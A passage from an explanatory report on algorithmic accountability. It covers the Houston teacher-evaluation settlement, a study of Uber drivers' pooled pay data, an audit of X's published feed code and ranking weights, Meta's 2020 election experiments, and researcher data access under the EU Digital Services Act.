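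The parties settled the case in October 2017. According to a union press release reposted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 in legal fees (*Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method*, American School & University, 2017). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

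### Who gets to see a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet and SAS both objected that an explanation would expose their trade secrets. The European and American courts took the objection seriously but dealt with it differently.

In the EU, a company that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's personal data has to show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at risk, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. The authority or court can also use this procedure to check an explanation. The Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to receive a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule. An authority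 could examine these scores without giving her other people's data. But its staff have a duty of secrecy, so the public may never learn what they found.

In Houston, Smith accepted that the teachers could not force SAS to reveal its secrets. But the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. The remedy was to stop using the scores for dismissals, which protected the teachers' jobs but did not require SAS to disclose how EVAAS worked.

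American courts don't always rule this way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider a COMPAS score in sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Houston's school district also argued that its score was only one factor, but Smith found it unbelievable that a hearing officer would ignore the score the district used to define an ineffective teacher. In either country, an organisation's written policies and targets may therefore help show how much a score actually counted.

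### What Uber drivers learned by pooling their data

People can use the right to a copy of their data without showing that a computer made a decision about them. When many people combine their copies, they can study a whole system. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study Uber's pay in the UK. The University of Oxford researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that requests data on drivers' behalf, to analyse more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024.

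Uber used to charge passengers by time and distance and keep a fixed share, most recently 25%. In February 2023 it began to introduce "dynamic pricing", which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. It also stopped showing drivers the fare, and it forbids them to ask passengers what they paid. But the fares were still in the files it had to send to drivers who requested their data.

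| Measure | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour available for work, adjusted for inflation | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to or carrying passengers, adjusted for inflation | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average cut per trip (mean) | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's cut on the middle trip (median) | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs | £8.47 | £11.70 |

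Uber had said that its cut had been stable for years, and the mean did stay the same, because Uber took a much larger cut of some fares, sometimes over half, and lost money on others. It also tended to take a larger percentage of higher fares. A company that does this can report a stable average cut while keeping a larger share of the money. For example, if Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average cut is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

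The last row of the table may overstate the change. Binns and colleagues don't mention adjusting its two figures for inflation, and prices in Britain rose quickly between the two periods.

Each driver's file contained about 5,800 trips on average, enough to show that Uber's cut varied, but not whether a fall in that driver's pay came from the new pricing, a quiet area or different working hours. Of the 114 drivers with records for the full year before and after the change, 93 earned less per hour and 21 earned more. The drivers who did better tended to accept more of the trips Uber offered, though the difference was small. The data can't show whether Uber rewards drivers for accepting trips, as some drivers suspected, or whether drivers accept more trips when they get better offers.

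The researchers also tested whether drivers could still predict their pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips and tested it on another's. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 for 2022, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 for 2023. The researchers concluded that drivers' experience had lost much of its value, but this is doubtful because their models trained on 2017 and 2019 trips both scored 0.83 for 2024.

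Uber's records may have contributed to the odd result. For a year from February 2022, the field for the original fare did not match what passengers paid. The researchers therefore had no usable figures for Uber's cut in the year before dynamic pricing. They also had to match payments to trips by time because the files had no trip numbers. Uber could have removed much of this uncertainty by supplying trip numbers, definitions of each field and the dates on which it changed its pricing in each region.

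Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint, a trade news site. The sample has limits. Britain has about 100,000 Uber drivers, and those who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be unusually dissatisfied, although their ages and gender were similar to those of drivers in general. Binns and colleagues also say they cannot separate the effects of dynamic pricing on pay and waiting time from those of changes in demand or the number of drivers. These limits matter less for the finding that Uber's cut now varies from trip to trip, because that follows directly from the new pricing. Worker Info Exchange's estimate that British drivers lost $1.6 billion in a year is much weaker, because it applies a rise in Uber's worldwide commission to the UK.

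Since around the end of 2024, Uber has shown drivers its average cut for each week. It subtracts passenger discounts and some fees from its own share, so its figures are not directly comparable with the study's. A weekly average also doesn't show that Uber takes a larger cut of expensive trips.

Pooling drivers' data takes a lot of work. A typical driver's data came in 40 to 45 files, and Worker Info Exchange often had to complain to regulators or use lawyers to get Uber to respond. Researchers elsewhere may need another source. In the United States, *FairFare* (2025) gathered 76,625 rides from 45 drivers to support a campaign for legislation. Passengers paid $24.71 on average, of which drivers received $13.60 in base pay, plus $2.82 in tips. These averages mix several pricing systems, because Uber does not publish when or where it changes them. The project influenced a Colorado law that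 requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction before they accept a ride.

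## What published source code shows: the feed of X

Uber's drivers had to work out its pricing from their own trip records, but X has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes that no other major social network has done anything similar. Source code, the instructions programmers write for a computer, can support mechanism claims directly because a reader can look up a rule instead of inferring it from results. But much of a feed's code passes posts to a model and multiplies the model's predictions by numbers that the company may keep elsewhere, so what an outsider can explain depends on what X released along with the code.

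### From Twitter's code to X's

Twitter published its first release on March 31, 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk promised that anyone interested would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". The release showed how the system collected, scored and filtered posts. It left out the trained models, the data behind them and many settings, and the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics called it "highly redacted". The ranking weights were not in the code either, but Twitter listed them in a notes file in a second repository. (A repository is a shared store of code that keeps its earlier versions, and each saved version is a commit.)

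Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates to this code, in July 2023 and September 2025, although Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) reports that X never updated it. Two is very few for a system that, according to Musk, changed every 24 to 48 hours. The 2025 update added about 65,000 lines in a single commit. It showed that X could now use Grok to label posts, but not what instructions Grok received. It also named 30 ranking weights but set them all to zero, because the system fetches the real values from elsewhere when it runs.

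In January 2026 X published its source code again, in a new repository. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes X as saying it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning inputs that programmers had designed, such as a reputation score for authors. Phoenix, a model based on Grok's design, now makes predictions mainly from what each user has liked, replied to and shared. X published the scoring formula without its weights.

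The release of May 15, 2026 added code for classifying posts and placing advertisements, and included a small trained version of Phoenix that anyone can run. In *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, helloai described this release as the code "as it runs today", but X withheld the parameters of its production model, as *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026) points out.

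The largest release, on August 13, made the published code roughly 10 to 15 times bigger, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It added the ranking weights and the rules that hide or remove posts. According to an anonymous inventory, *What's missing*, X still withheld the prompts for its classifiers, some rule files, the live parameters of Phoenix, the advertising auction and the code that assembles each user's history. X had also replaced several severity cut-offs with the dummy value 9.99.

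| Release | Code | Ranking weights | Model parameters | Training data | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Large parts of the feed | In a separate notes file | No | No | Not applicable |
| September 2025 | Update of the same code | Names only | No | No | No |
| January 2026 | New, rewritten code | No | No | No | No |
| May 2026 | Adds classifiers and advertising | No | Small demonstration model | No | No |
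| August 2026 | Adds filters and many settings | Yes | Small demonstration model | No | No |

X has updated the code much more often since then. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an early December 2026 thread by the X user ThePeterMick, describes a release that changed 211 files. It also lists five successive values of one weight since August. In August, X tested some new posts on strangers if the author had fewer than 1,000 followers. By December, the limit was 50,000 followers, and X tested the posts only on people who read the language they were written in. X also reversed a rule about spam labels on replies within about a week. An explanation based on the August code may therefore already be wrong.

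### Tracing the 2025 code backwards

Bekavac and Mayer carried out the most careful audit of X's code so far. They examined the September 2025 version of the original repository rather than the 2026 repository, because they had begun before the new one appeared and X's help pages still referred to the original. Audits like theirs are rare. A review of 176 studies of online algorithms found only one that had inspected source code, and it was about news apps.

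The 2025 code is about 615,000 lines long, and even someone who read all of it would miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. The researchers therefore worked backwards from the finished timeline. They first listed the parts that X's help pages and staff posts had described as new or in use, but they did not treat those statements as evidence. Then they followed the connections from the code that assembles the timeline to each part on the list. If the "For You" feed never called a part, they set it aside. For the rest, they traced each piece of information back until they either found its origin in the release or reached something X had not published. They gave each part one of four grades.

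A part is *fully inspectable* if the release includes both the rule and its numbers, as with the filter that drops posts more than 48 hours old. It is *parameter-dependent* if readers can see the rule but X may set the numbers elsewhere. The discount for authors the viewer does not follow is in this category because 0.75 is only the default. A part is *interface-only* if the code calls another system and readers can see what kind of output it returns but not how it produces that output, as with Grok's labels. A part is *opaque* if only its name appears in the release.

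In X's code of March 2023, a paid checkmark multiplied the scores of a subscriber's posts by 4 for viewers who followed the author and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that these multipliers were gone by 2025, but that the ranking model still received the author's subscription status as an input. Outsiders can't tell from the code whether this input raises a post's score, lowers it or does neither. To find out, they would need X's model so that they could score the same posts with the checkmark switched on and off, as reporters did with gender in Rotterdam's model.

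Reading the code can also rule some things out, at least within the release. Grok can label a post as politically left, right or neutral. A programmer states in a comment that the label does not affect recommendations, and the researchers found no filter, multiplier or model input that uses it. However, the code can count how many posts of each kind it served to a viewer and log the counts with the viewer's user ID. This logging is off by default, and the release does not show whether X has turned it on or who uses the logs. European data protection law treats political opinions as especially sensitive, so a regulator would have good reason to ask X about both points.

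Other labels include "spam", "low quality" and "slop". The release does not define any of them, and their names are weak evidence of what they cover. For comparison, Bekavac and Mayer cite a list of blocked websites in files from Meta's AI agent Muse. The list is called a "safety blocklist" and includes The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

### Thirteen places where the trail ends

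The researchers found 13 "dead-ends", points where code in use depends on something missing from the release. The table gives each dead-end's grade and compares it with what X has published in 2026. "Unclear" means the missing piece belonged to the old design and may not exist in the new one.

| Missing from the 2025 release | Grade | In the 2026 releases |
|---|---|---|
| The main ranking model, Navi | Interface only | X now describes ranking by Phoenix instead |
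| The alternative ranking model, Phoenix | Interface only | Design and small version published, live parameters withheld |
| The system that scores how well posts fit a viewer's interests | Interface only | Probably obsolete |
| Settings and data for authors' reputation scores | Parameter-dependent | Probably obsolete |
| The model and prompts behind Grok's labels | Interface only | Surrounding code published, prompts withheld |
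| Definitions of Grok's labels, including the political ones | Opaque | Effects of some labels described |
| The key to Grok's topic categories | Interface only | Unclear |
| How X selects "evergreen" posts for extra distribution | Opaque | Unclear |
| How X fills its index of evergreen videos | Interface only | Unclear |
| How accounts get gold, grey and older checkmarks | Opaque | Unclear |
| The code behind the feed's row of videos | Opaque | Unclear |
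| Live values of the 30 ranking weights | Parameter-dependent | Weights published for the new system |
| Live on/off switches, such as the one for Grok's labels | Parameter-dependent | Many published, but not all |

The August release supplied the weights, the missing information that matters most for explaining what X rewards. Outsiders could now look up the reply weight to distinguish the hypothetical feeds A and B, which have reply weights of 20 and 2. They still could not learn why the model gave one viewer a 2% chance of replying to one post. X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker outside the company. This is true of the small version, which is useful for learning how the parts fit together, but its predictions may differ from those of the model that ranks real feeds.

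A single unpublished switch can leave it uncertain whether a mechanism is in use. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to the published description of the reply label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's score, but the switch that would put this into effect is not public. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* argues that it is probably on, because X would be unlikely to look up the labels of 200 posts for every feed and then ignore them. That is reasonable, but companies do run such lookups as tests. Bekavac and Mayer found one in the 2025 code that fetched evergreen videos and discarded the results.

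Publishing Grok's prompts would not fully explain its labels either. The 2025 system labels each post once and stores the result, and Grok might produce a different label if an auditor ran it again. To find out why a filter removed a particular post, the auditor would also need the stored label. Bekavac and Mayer recommend publishing Grok's prompts, its error rates for each label, the live settings, a list of the code in use, and a new version whenever the running system changes.

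### Code that X no longer uses

Some apparent gaps in the release come from leftover code. The 2025 update rebuilt the feed but left three older versions of its code in the repository, and these refer to 36 settings that the release does not define. The researchers found all 36, with their default values, in the July 2023 version. The settings include 17 old ranking weights, as well as filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. As far as the researchers could tell, nothing in the 2025 feed uses this code.

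The 2025 repository includes genuine code containing the word "competitor", but that code does not support the claim that X's current feed hides links to its rivals. A reporter searching the repository could easily have made that claim, and Bekavac and Mayer write that they would have made similar mistakes if they had not checked which code the feed calls. Their check is limited to the connections in the released code, and X may run something else.

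Readers of the newer code similarly disagree about age limits. According to the December thread, the feed drops posts after 48 hours, a fixed rule in the 2025 code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the August release, found separate age limits for different sources of posts and describes a universal 48-hour limit as too broad. Anyone who repeats the rule should at least say which version of the code it comes from.

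### What −55.72 means

*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* reports that by early December 2026, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested", the button for seeing less of something, had a weight of −55.72. The thread gives a date for these numbers but does not identify the commit, so readers cannot go straight to the exact version of the code. Bekavac and Mayer link every claim to one archived commit, which is better practice for anyone publishing numbers from code.

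Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that a viewer will like a post and a 0.1% chance that they will press "not interested". If we ignore other reactions, the score is the sum of these two chances, each multiplied by its weight. The second column shows the result if the chance of "not interested" rises to 0.3%.

| Part of the score | 0.1% chance of "not interested" | 0.3% chance of "not interested" |
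|---|---|---|
| Like: 0.708 × 0.20 | 0.1416 | 0.1416 |
| "Not interested": −55.72 × the chance | −0.0557 | −0.1672 |
| Total | 0.0859 | −0.0256 |

Raising the chance by 0.2 percentage points turns the score from positive to negative, with the total reaching zero at a chance of about 0.25%. The August code converts negative totals into scores in a narrow band just above zero, so the post's total of −0.0256 would become a small positive score. The post would still rank below every post whose total was not negative.

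The weights in this example multiply predictions about one viewer, and nobody has pressed anything. The formula does not keep a running score for each post, so a real press does not take 55.72 points off the post, contrary to the popular reading. The model can use a press as information later, which may raise its estimate for similar posts. The size of any increase depends on the model's parameters, which X has not published.

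The popular reading probably persists because its arithmetic gives the right total for a large group of viewers. If 1,000 viewers all had the chances in the first column, the expected totals would be 200 likes and one "not interested". Their scores would add up to 85.9, the same as awarding 0.708 points for each like and deducting 55.72 for the one "not interested". But X never ranks a post by this sum, so a post that annoys many people can still appear at the top for a viewer who is likely to enjoy it.

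The December weights again show that a weight's size is a poor guide to how seriously X takes a reaction. A mute had a weight of −58.8 and a block only −31.2, although most people would consider a block the stronger rejection. A weight can also grow in size while mattering less relative to other weights. The weight for "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, which the thread describes as a larger penalty. But in August the weight for a like was 0.5, so "not interested" weighed 86 times as much as a like, compared with 79 times in December.

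### Numbers that went astray

On the day of the August release, Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers that "one report can destroy your entire post". Four days later, Antipov (2026) claimed in the headline of *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that copying a link is worth 40 likes. Both statements treat the weights on predictions as if they were the values of real actions, an error that X's programmers had explained in a long comment in the code. The ratio is also out of date. In December the weight for copying a link was still 20, but a higher weight for likes had cut the ratio from 40 to about 28.

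This doesn't prove that reports are harmless, because a coordinated campaign could still influence moderators, the safety systems or the model's later training. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* includes this caveat, which the shorter posts omit.

The 2023 weights have also been reported inconsistently. In the notes file that Twitter published, a like had a weight of 0.5, a retweet 1, a reply 13.5, a reply that the tweet's author engages with 75, and a report −369. A reply therefore had 27 times the weight of a like and 13.5 times that of a retweet, but the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics equated a reply with 27 retweets. The center may have confused likes with retweets, or it may have used the first version of the file. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that Twitter changed the file soon after the release.

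In 2026 helloai gave the correct values of −369 and 75 but said that they came from a "leaked file" and that the penalty applied to posts that had been reported. Twitter had published the file itself, and the penalty applied to the predicted chance that a post would be reported. The first mistake matters to a journalist because a leak might show something the company wanted to hide, whereas this file was the company's own description of its system.

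Outsiders can also use published code to check what a company's staff say, such as Nikita Bier's remark about a 15-fold boost for friends' posts. In the August code, X adds 15 to the normal reply weight of 5 when two people follow each other and the post is an original one. The resulting weight of 20 is four times the normal weight, not 15 times. Bier may have been describing an earlier setting, or may have described adding 15 as multiplying by 15.

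The code occasionally supports a claim about purpose. For example, one filter keeps certain posts out of recommendations during Brazil's 2026 elections. The programmers quoted the relevant Brazilian law in a comment above the filter, but few of the weights come with such a clear reason.

### Labels that users can look up

With the August release, X began testing a tool that shows people the labels on their own accounts and posts. Some labels stop X from recommending a post to strangers, which users often call shadowbanning. X says the tool is meant to let people check whether X is limiting their reach. On a settings page called "Under the Hood", users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file showing any labels from the previous calendar month. Social Media Today reports that X started with a random group of accounts at least a year old.

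A label, read with the published rules, can help explain how X treated a particular post. In the August code, X skips 26 of the checks it applies to strangers' posts when the viewer follows the author. If only a user's followers see a post, the user can look for a label that triggers one of those checks. This works less well if the file gives only totals, as TechCrunch's description suggests, because the user may not know which post received the label. The file also doesn't show why a classifier assigned the label. A post with no label may still reach few people because the model predicts little interest in it.

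Coleman suggested that users give the code and their data to a chatbot and ask what affects their posts. A chatbot can search the code much faster than most people. Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude models for this, but checked every claim against the code themselves. A user who can't do that may be convinced by an explanation that relies on an unused setting or a missing prediction.

### Critics and X's answers

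The NYU Center for Social Media and Politics examined Twitter's code in 2023 and found no sign that it was fake, but asked whether the release was a distraction from Twitter's decision to close the data channel that outside researchers relied on. Milli and colleagues had used that channel just weeks earlier to compare two timelines. For studying how a feed affects people, the channel was probably more useful than the code.

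Criticism of the January 2026 release was harsher. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could really audit X with what it had published. Musk had already conceded that the algorithm was "dumb" and needed "massive improvements", but argued that people could at least watch X trying to improve it, and that no other social media company allowed this. His comparison is fair, but X can publish more than other companies do and still not publish enough for an audit.

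In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), he also said that X would invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched the code, which publishing code cannot prove by itself. It's FOSS compared this promise with earlier ones that Musk had not kept. The August release did not include the entire codebase, but it partly answered the sceptics by supplying the weights and filters, and X has kept updating it.

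Bekavac and Mayer raise a more basic objection, which also applies to their own work. They could audit the feed only because X chose to publish code and decided which parts to include. Outsiders can't tell whether an omission protects a legitimate secret or hides something embarrassing without seeing what was left out.

### Does disclosure help people cheat?

In July, Musk said he was waiting because staff first had to look for security flaws. Bekavac and Mayer mention two broader reasons that any large platform might give. Publication could reveal trade secrets, and organised spammers could use detailed moderation rules to avoid detection. The second reason is much stronger for some parts of the system than for others.

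Knowing a ranking weight does little to help someone game the feed, because the weight multiplies a prediction that the author of a post doesn't control. An author who learns that replies count for a lot still has to write something that the model predicts people will reply to. Many will try baiting readers. In November, three months after the weights came out, X added its labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and the code names a check for "copy link bait". The timing suggests that publishing the weights may have encouraged such posts, but doesn't prove it. Facebook had the same problem with comment bait, although it hadn't published its weights.

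The cut-offs that X replaced with 9.99 are easier to exploit. A spammer who knew how severe a post must be before a filter removes it could aim just below that level. The live model would be even more useful to spammers, who could test thousands of drafts on it before posting any. But they would also need realistic histories of the viewers they wanted to reach. The training data raise a different problem because they record what real people read, liked and blocked.

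These reasons justify withholding some material, but not everything X left out of the release. Describing how X selects evergreen content, for example, would reveal much less about its spam defences than publishing the cut-offs would. X could also explain in general terms what "low quality" means without publishing the exact prompt, and release its error rates for that label.

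## Access to platforms' internal data

X's published code shows how its feed combines predictions, but not what the model predicted for a particular viewer, which experiments that viewer was part of, or what X had recently changed. Large platforms keep these records for their own use. Outsiders can get access to them if a company invites them to collaborate, or through a legal right of access, which so far exists mainly in the EU. Joint research with Meta has produced some of the largest experiments on feeds, but Meta set the terms. The EU right doesn't depend on a company's goodwill, but a year after regulators began taking applications, it had given researchers little data.

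### The end of free data

Researchers used to be able to study public posts in bulk without a platform's invitation or a law granting them access, because platforms offered interfaces, usually called APIs, that let outside software request posts and reaction counts. Twitter ended free academic access in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking public posts, in 2024, as Boutopoulou notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (2026). Meta's replacement, the Content Library, is for academic and non-profit researchers, which excludes most of the newsrooms that had relied on CrowdTangle. In Britain, an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers, according to Smart Data Research UK's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026).

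The free interfaces showed which public posts drew reactions. They didn't show who had seen a post or which other posts it had been chosen over for a place in the feed, so restoring them would help mostly with behaviour claims.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to work with a group of academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to study its effects on that year's US presidential election. Meta paid for the research but did not pay the academics. The team registered its hypotheses and methods in advance, and the academics had the final say over the papers' content. But only Meta's employees could access the raw data, so the academics depended on them to prepare it.

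The first four papers came out in July 2023. Three of them reported experiments on users who had agreed to take part and answered surveys. Meta changed the feeds of randomly chosen participants and left the other participants' feeds unchanged.

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw and did | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order instead of the algorithm (Facebook and Instagram) | More political and untrustworthy content, less uncivil content on Facebook, less time spent on both | None detected |
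| No reshared posts (Facebook) | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources, and fewer clicks | None detected, though participants knew less about the news |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources (Facebook) | More content from the other political side, less uncivil language | None detected |

The fourth paper covered 208 million American Facebook users and involved no experiment. It compared the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with what did appear and with what they reacted to. Liberal and conservative audiences were further apart at each step. Outsiders can't normally see what could have appeared. Even with this data, the comparison doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because what a person sees also depends on how often they open the app and how far they scroll.

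The chronological-feed experiment by Andrew Guess and colleagues shows how much a platform's cooperation can add. It covered about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users for three months from late September 2020. Meta could set the feed and record what appeared in it, whereas Gauthier and colleagues had to ask most of their participants whether they had stayed on the assigned feed.

The lack of an effect on attitudes is harder to interpret. Three months may be too short to change them, and people's views may barely move in the last weeks of an election campaign. Each participant's feed also changed while almost everyone else's stayed the same, so the experiment can't show what would happen if Facebook switched off ranking for the whole country. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, nonetheless presented the papers as further evidence that the platforms' key features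 do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation, a much broader claim than three months of altered feeds can support.

### "Independence by permission"

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, published his assessment alongside the papers. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called it "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model for later collaborations. Meta knew what data it had and the academics did not, so the company could influence which questions they asked without refusing a request.

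An earlier project, Social Science One, had already shown what can go wrong when outsiders can't see the raw data. Through it, Facebook gave researchers a large dataset about links shared on the platform. In 2021 the company admitted that the dataset had left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings it couldn't infer. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, had noticed that the figures didn't match a report Facebook had published. Even if the omission was an honest mistake, the researchers had been analysing the wrong population and could discover this only by luck.

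A more serious difficulty with the 2020 studies emerged in September 2024. Around the election, while the chronological experiment was running, Meta introduced emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Many of these measures changed ranking. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues showed that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources on Facebook fell by at least 24% after these changes.

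Changes to ranking during a randomised experiment affect people with an algorithmic feed and largely bypass people with a chronological one, whereas most other changes reach both groups equally. Guess and colleagues had found that untrustworthy content rose by about two-thirds on Facebook when the algorithm was off. The experiment had compared the chronological feed partly with an emergency version of the algorithm, which Meta later withdrew, so the result could easily mislead readers into thinking that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from such content.

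Guess and colleagues replied they had warned in their paper that the results might differ with another ranking system or outside a polarised election campaign. Meta replied that the emergency measures were public knowledge, and it had announced some of them in November 2020. Both replies have some merit. The experiment still measured a real difference, and Bagchi and colleagues did not show that the finding about attitudes was wrong. But readers can't tell from a general warning how much the emergency measures affected the results. To work that out, researchers would need a dated list of the changes and the results for each group before and after them.

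### What Article 40 provides

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act creates a right to data that doesn't require an invitation from the company. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list of covered services in August 2026, with ChatGPT classed as a search engine. People can use the article to seek public data, non-public data or an explanation of the system, each under different rules.

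Article 40(12) lets researchers apply directly to the platform for public data. They do not have to belong to an institution, but they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and use it only for research that contributes to understanding "systemic risks" in the EU. These risks include illegal content and harm to elections, children or fundamental rights.

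For non-public data, Article 40(4) requires approval from a regulator. Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, and the one in the country where the platform is based makes the decision. The procedure comes from the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), adopted in July 2025 and in force since October 29 of that year:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the coordinator at home or to the one in the platform's country. The application has to say which data the project needs, why it needs them and how the team will protect them. Applicants must also belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge.
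2. The coordinator in the platform's country has 80 working days, or about four months, to decide, and can extend this if it gives reasons. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets a deadline and the conditions of access.
3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It may argue only that it doesn't have the data, or that access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator then has 15 days to rule.
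4. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, which may last up to 40 working days. The coordinator can decline to take part.

Under the regulation, a company cannot refuse access simply because the data are commercially valuable, but commercial concerns can justify stricter conditions. The preamble's examples of what researchers can request include records of what individual users saw, the data used to personalise recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Platforms must also supply the documentation needed to understand the data. Uber's drivers did not have this help and had to guess what some fields in their files meant.

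The list is broad, but it doesn't mention the trained ranking model. Article 40 also doesn't let researchers make a platform run a new experiment of the kind the academics ran with Meta.

Article 40(3) comes closest to a right to an explanation of a whole system. It obliges a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms when the Commission or the coordinator asks, which is much more than the "main parameters" that Article 27 requires platforms to publish. In January 2025 the Commission used its investigative powers to demand X's internal documents on its recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered X to preserve documents about future changes. Platforms give such answers to the regulator, but the public may later learn some of their contents because the Commission has to publish a version of its decisions.

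### The record so far

Researchers have been able to request public data since 2023. In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision, which Republicans in the US Congress had released. For the first five months, X had no process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on the requests part-time. The access it granted matched a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month.

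The Commission also held in its decision that X can't charge eligible researchers for public data, turn them away because they live outside the EU, or forbid them to scrape that data (collect it from the website with their own software). That should help people who test feeds from outside, although a platform may still block a scraper before finding out who is using it. X.AI Holdings, a parent company that the Commission held liable, asked the EU's General Court in February 2026 to annul the decision. One of its eight arguments, listed in EUR-Lex's *X.AI Holdings v Commission* (2026), is that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly. If the court agrees, researchers could lose much of what they gained from the decision.

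In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta had also failed to give researchers adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Their procedures often left researchers with partial or unreliable data, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denied breaking the law. On November 30, 2026 the Commission accepted binding promises from Meta, but its announcement, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, describes only changes to how users report content and contest moderation.

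Fines under the Digital Services Act now total €870 million, and 86% of that was imposed on the shopping platforms AliExpress and Temu, according to *EU’s Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026). The Commission opened a review of the whole Act on December 4, 2026.

Researchers have also sued for access. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International public data about Germany's election, but it later dismissed the case for lack of urgency. Peers notes that the EU's courts have not yet decided whether private parties can enforce the Act.

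Access to non-public data has progressed more slowly. By May 19, 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media platforms' data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that nobody had obtained access yet. Four months later there was still no approval, according to a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Coordinators publish a summary of every request they send to a platform, so the first success should be easy to spot.

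Goanta and Iamnitchi describe one refusal in *If at first you don't succeed*. They wanted TikTok data to study whether paid influencers and livestreams had unfairly boosted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on October 28, 2025, the day the website opened. The Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application on February 19, 2026, finding that it failed on five of seven grounds, including data security, independence from commercial interests and the justification for the data and time frames. It found that they had not proved they were researchers, although they worked full-time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of Ireland.

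Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves more than the regulator. They treated their application like one for a research grant, although it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court, and they applied before the regulators' guidance came out. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start, which is sensible but favours large universities. Ireland is also a bottleneck, since its regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 listed services when it published its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

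### Who is left out

Most journalists and teachers can't become vetted researchers because applicants must belong to a research organisation. This covers universities and institutes whose main purpose includes scientific research, which excludes newspapers and secondary schools. A university lecturer could qualify, but only for a research project, not to prepare a class. These limits follow from the seven criteria in Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, which lists affiliation first, rather than from an explicit ban.

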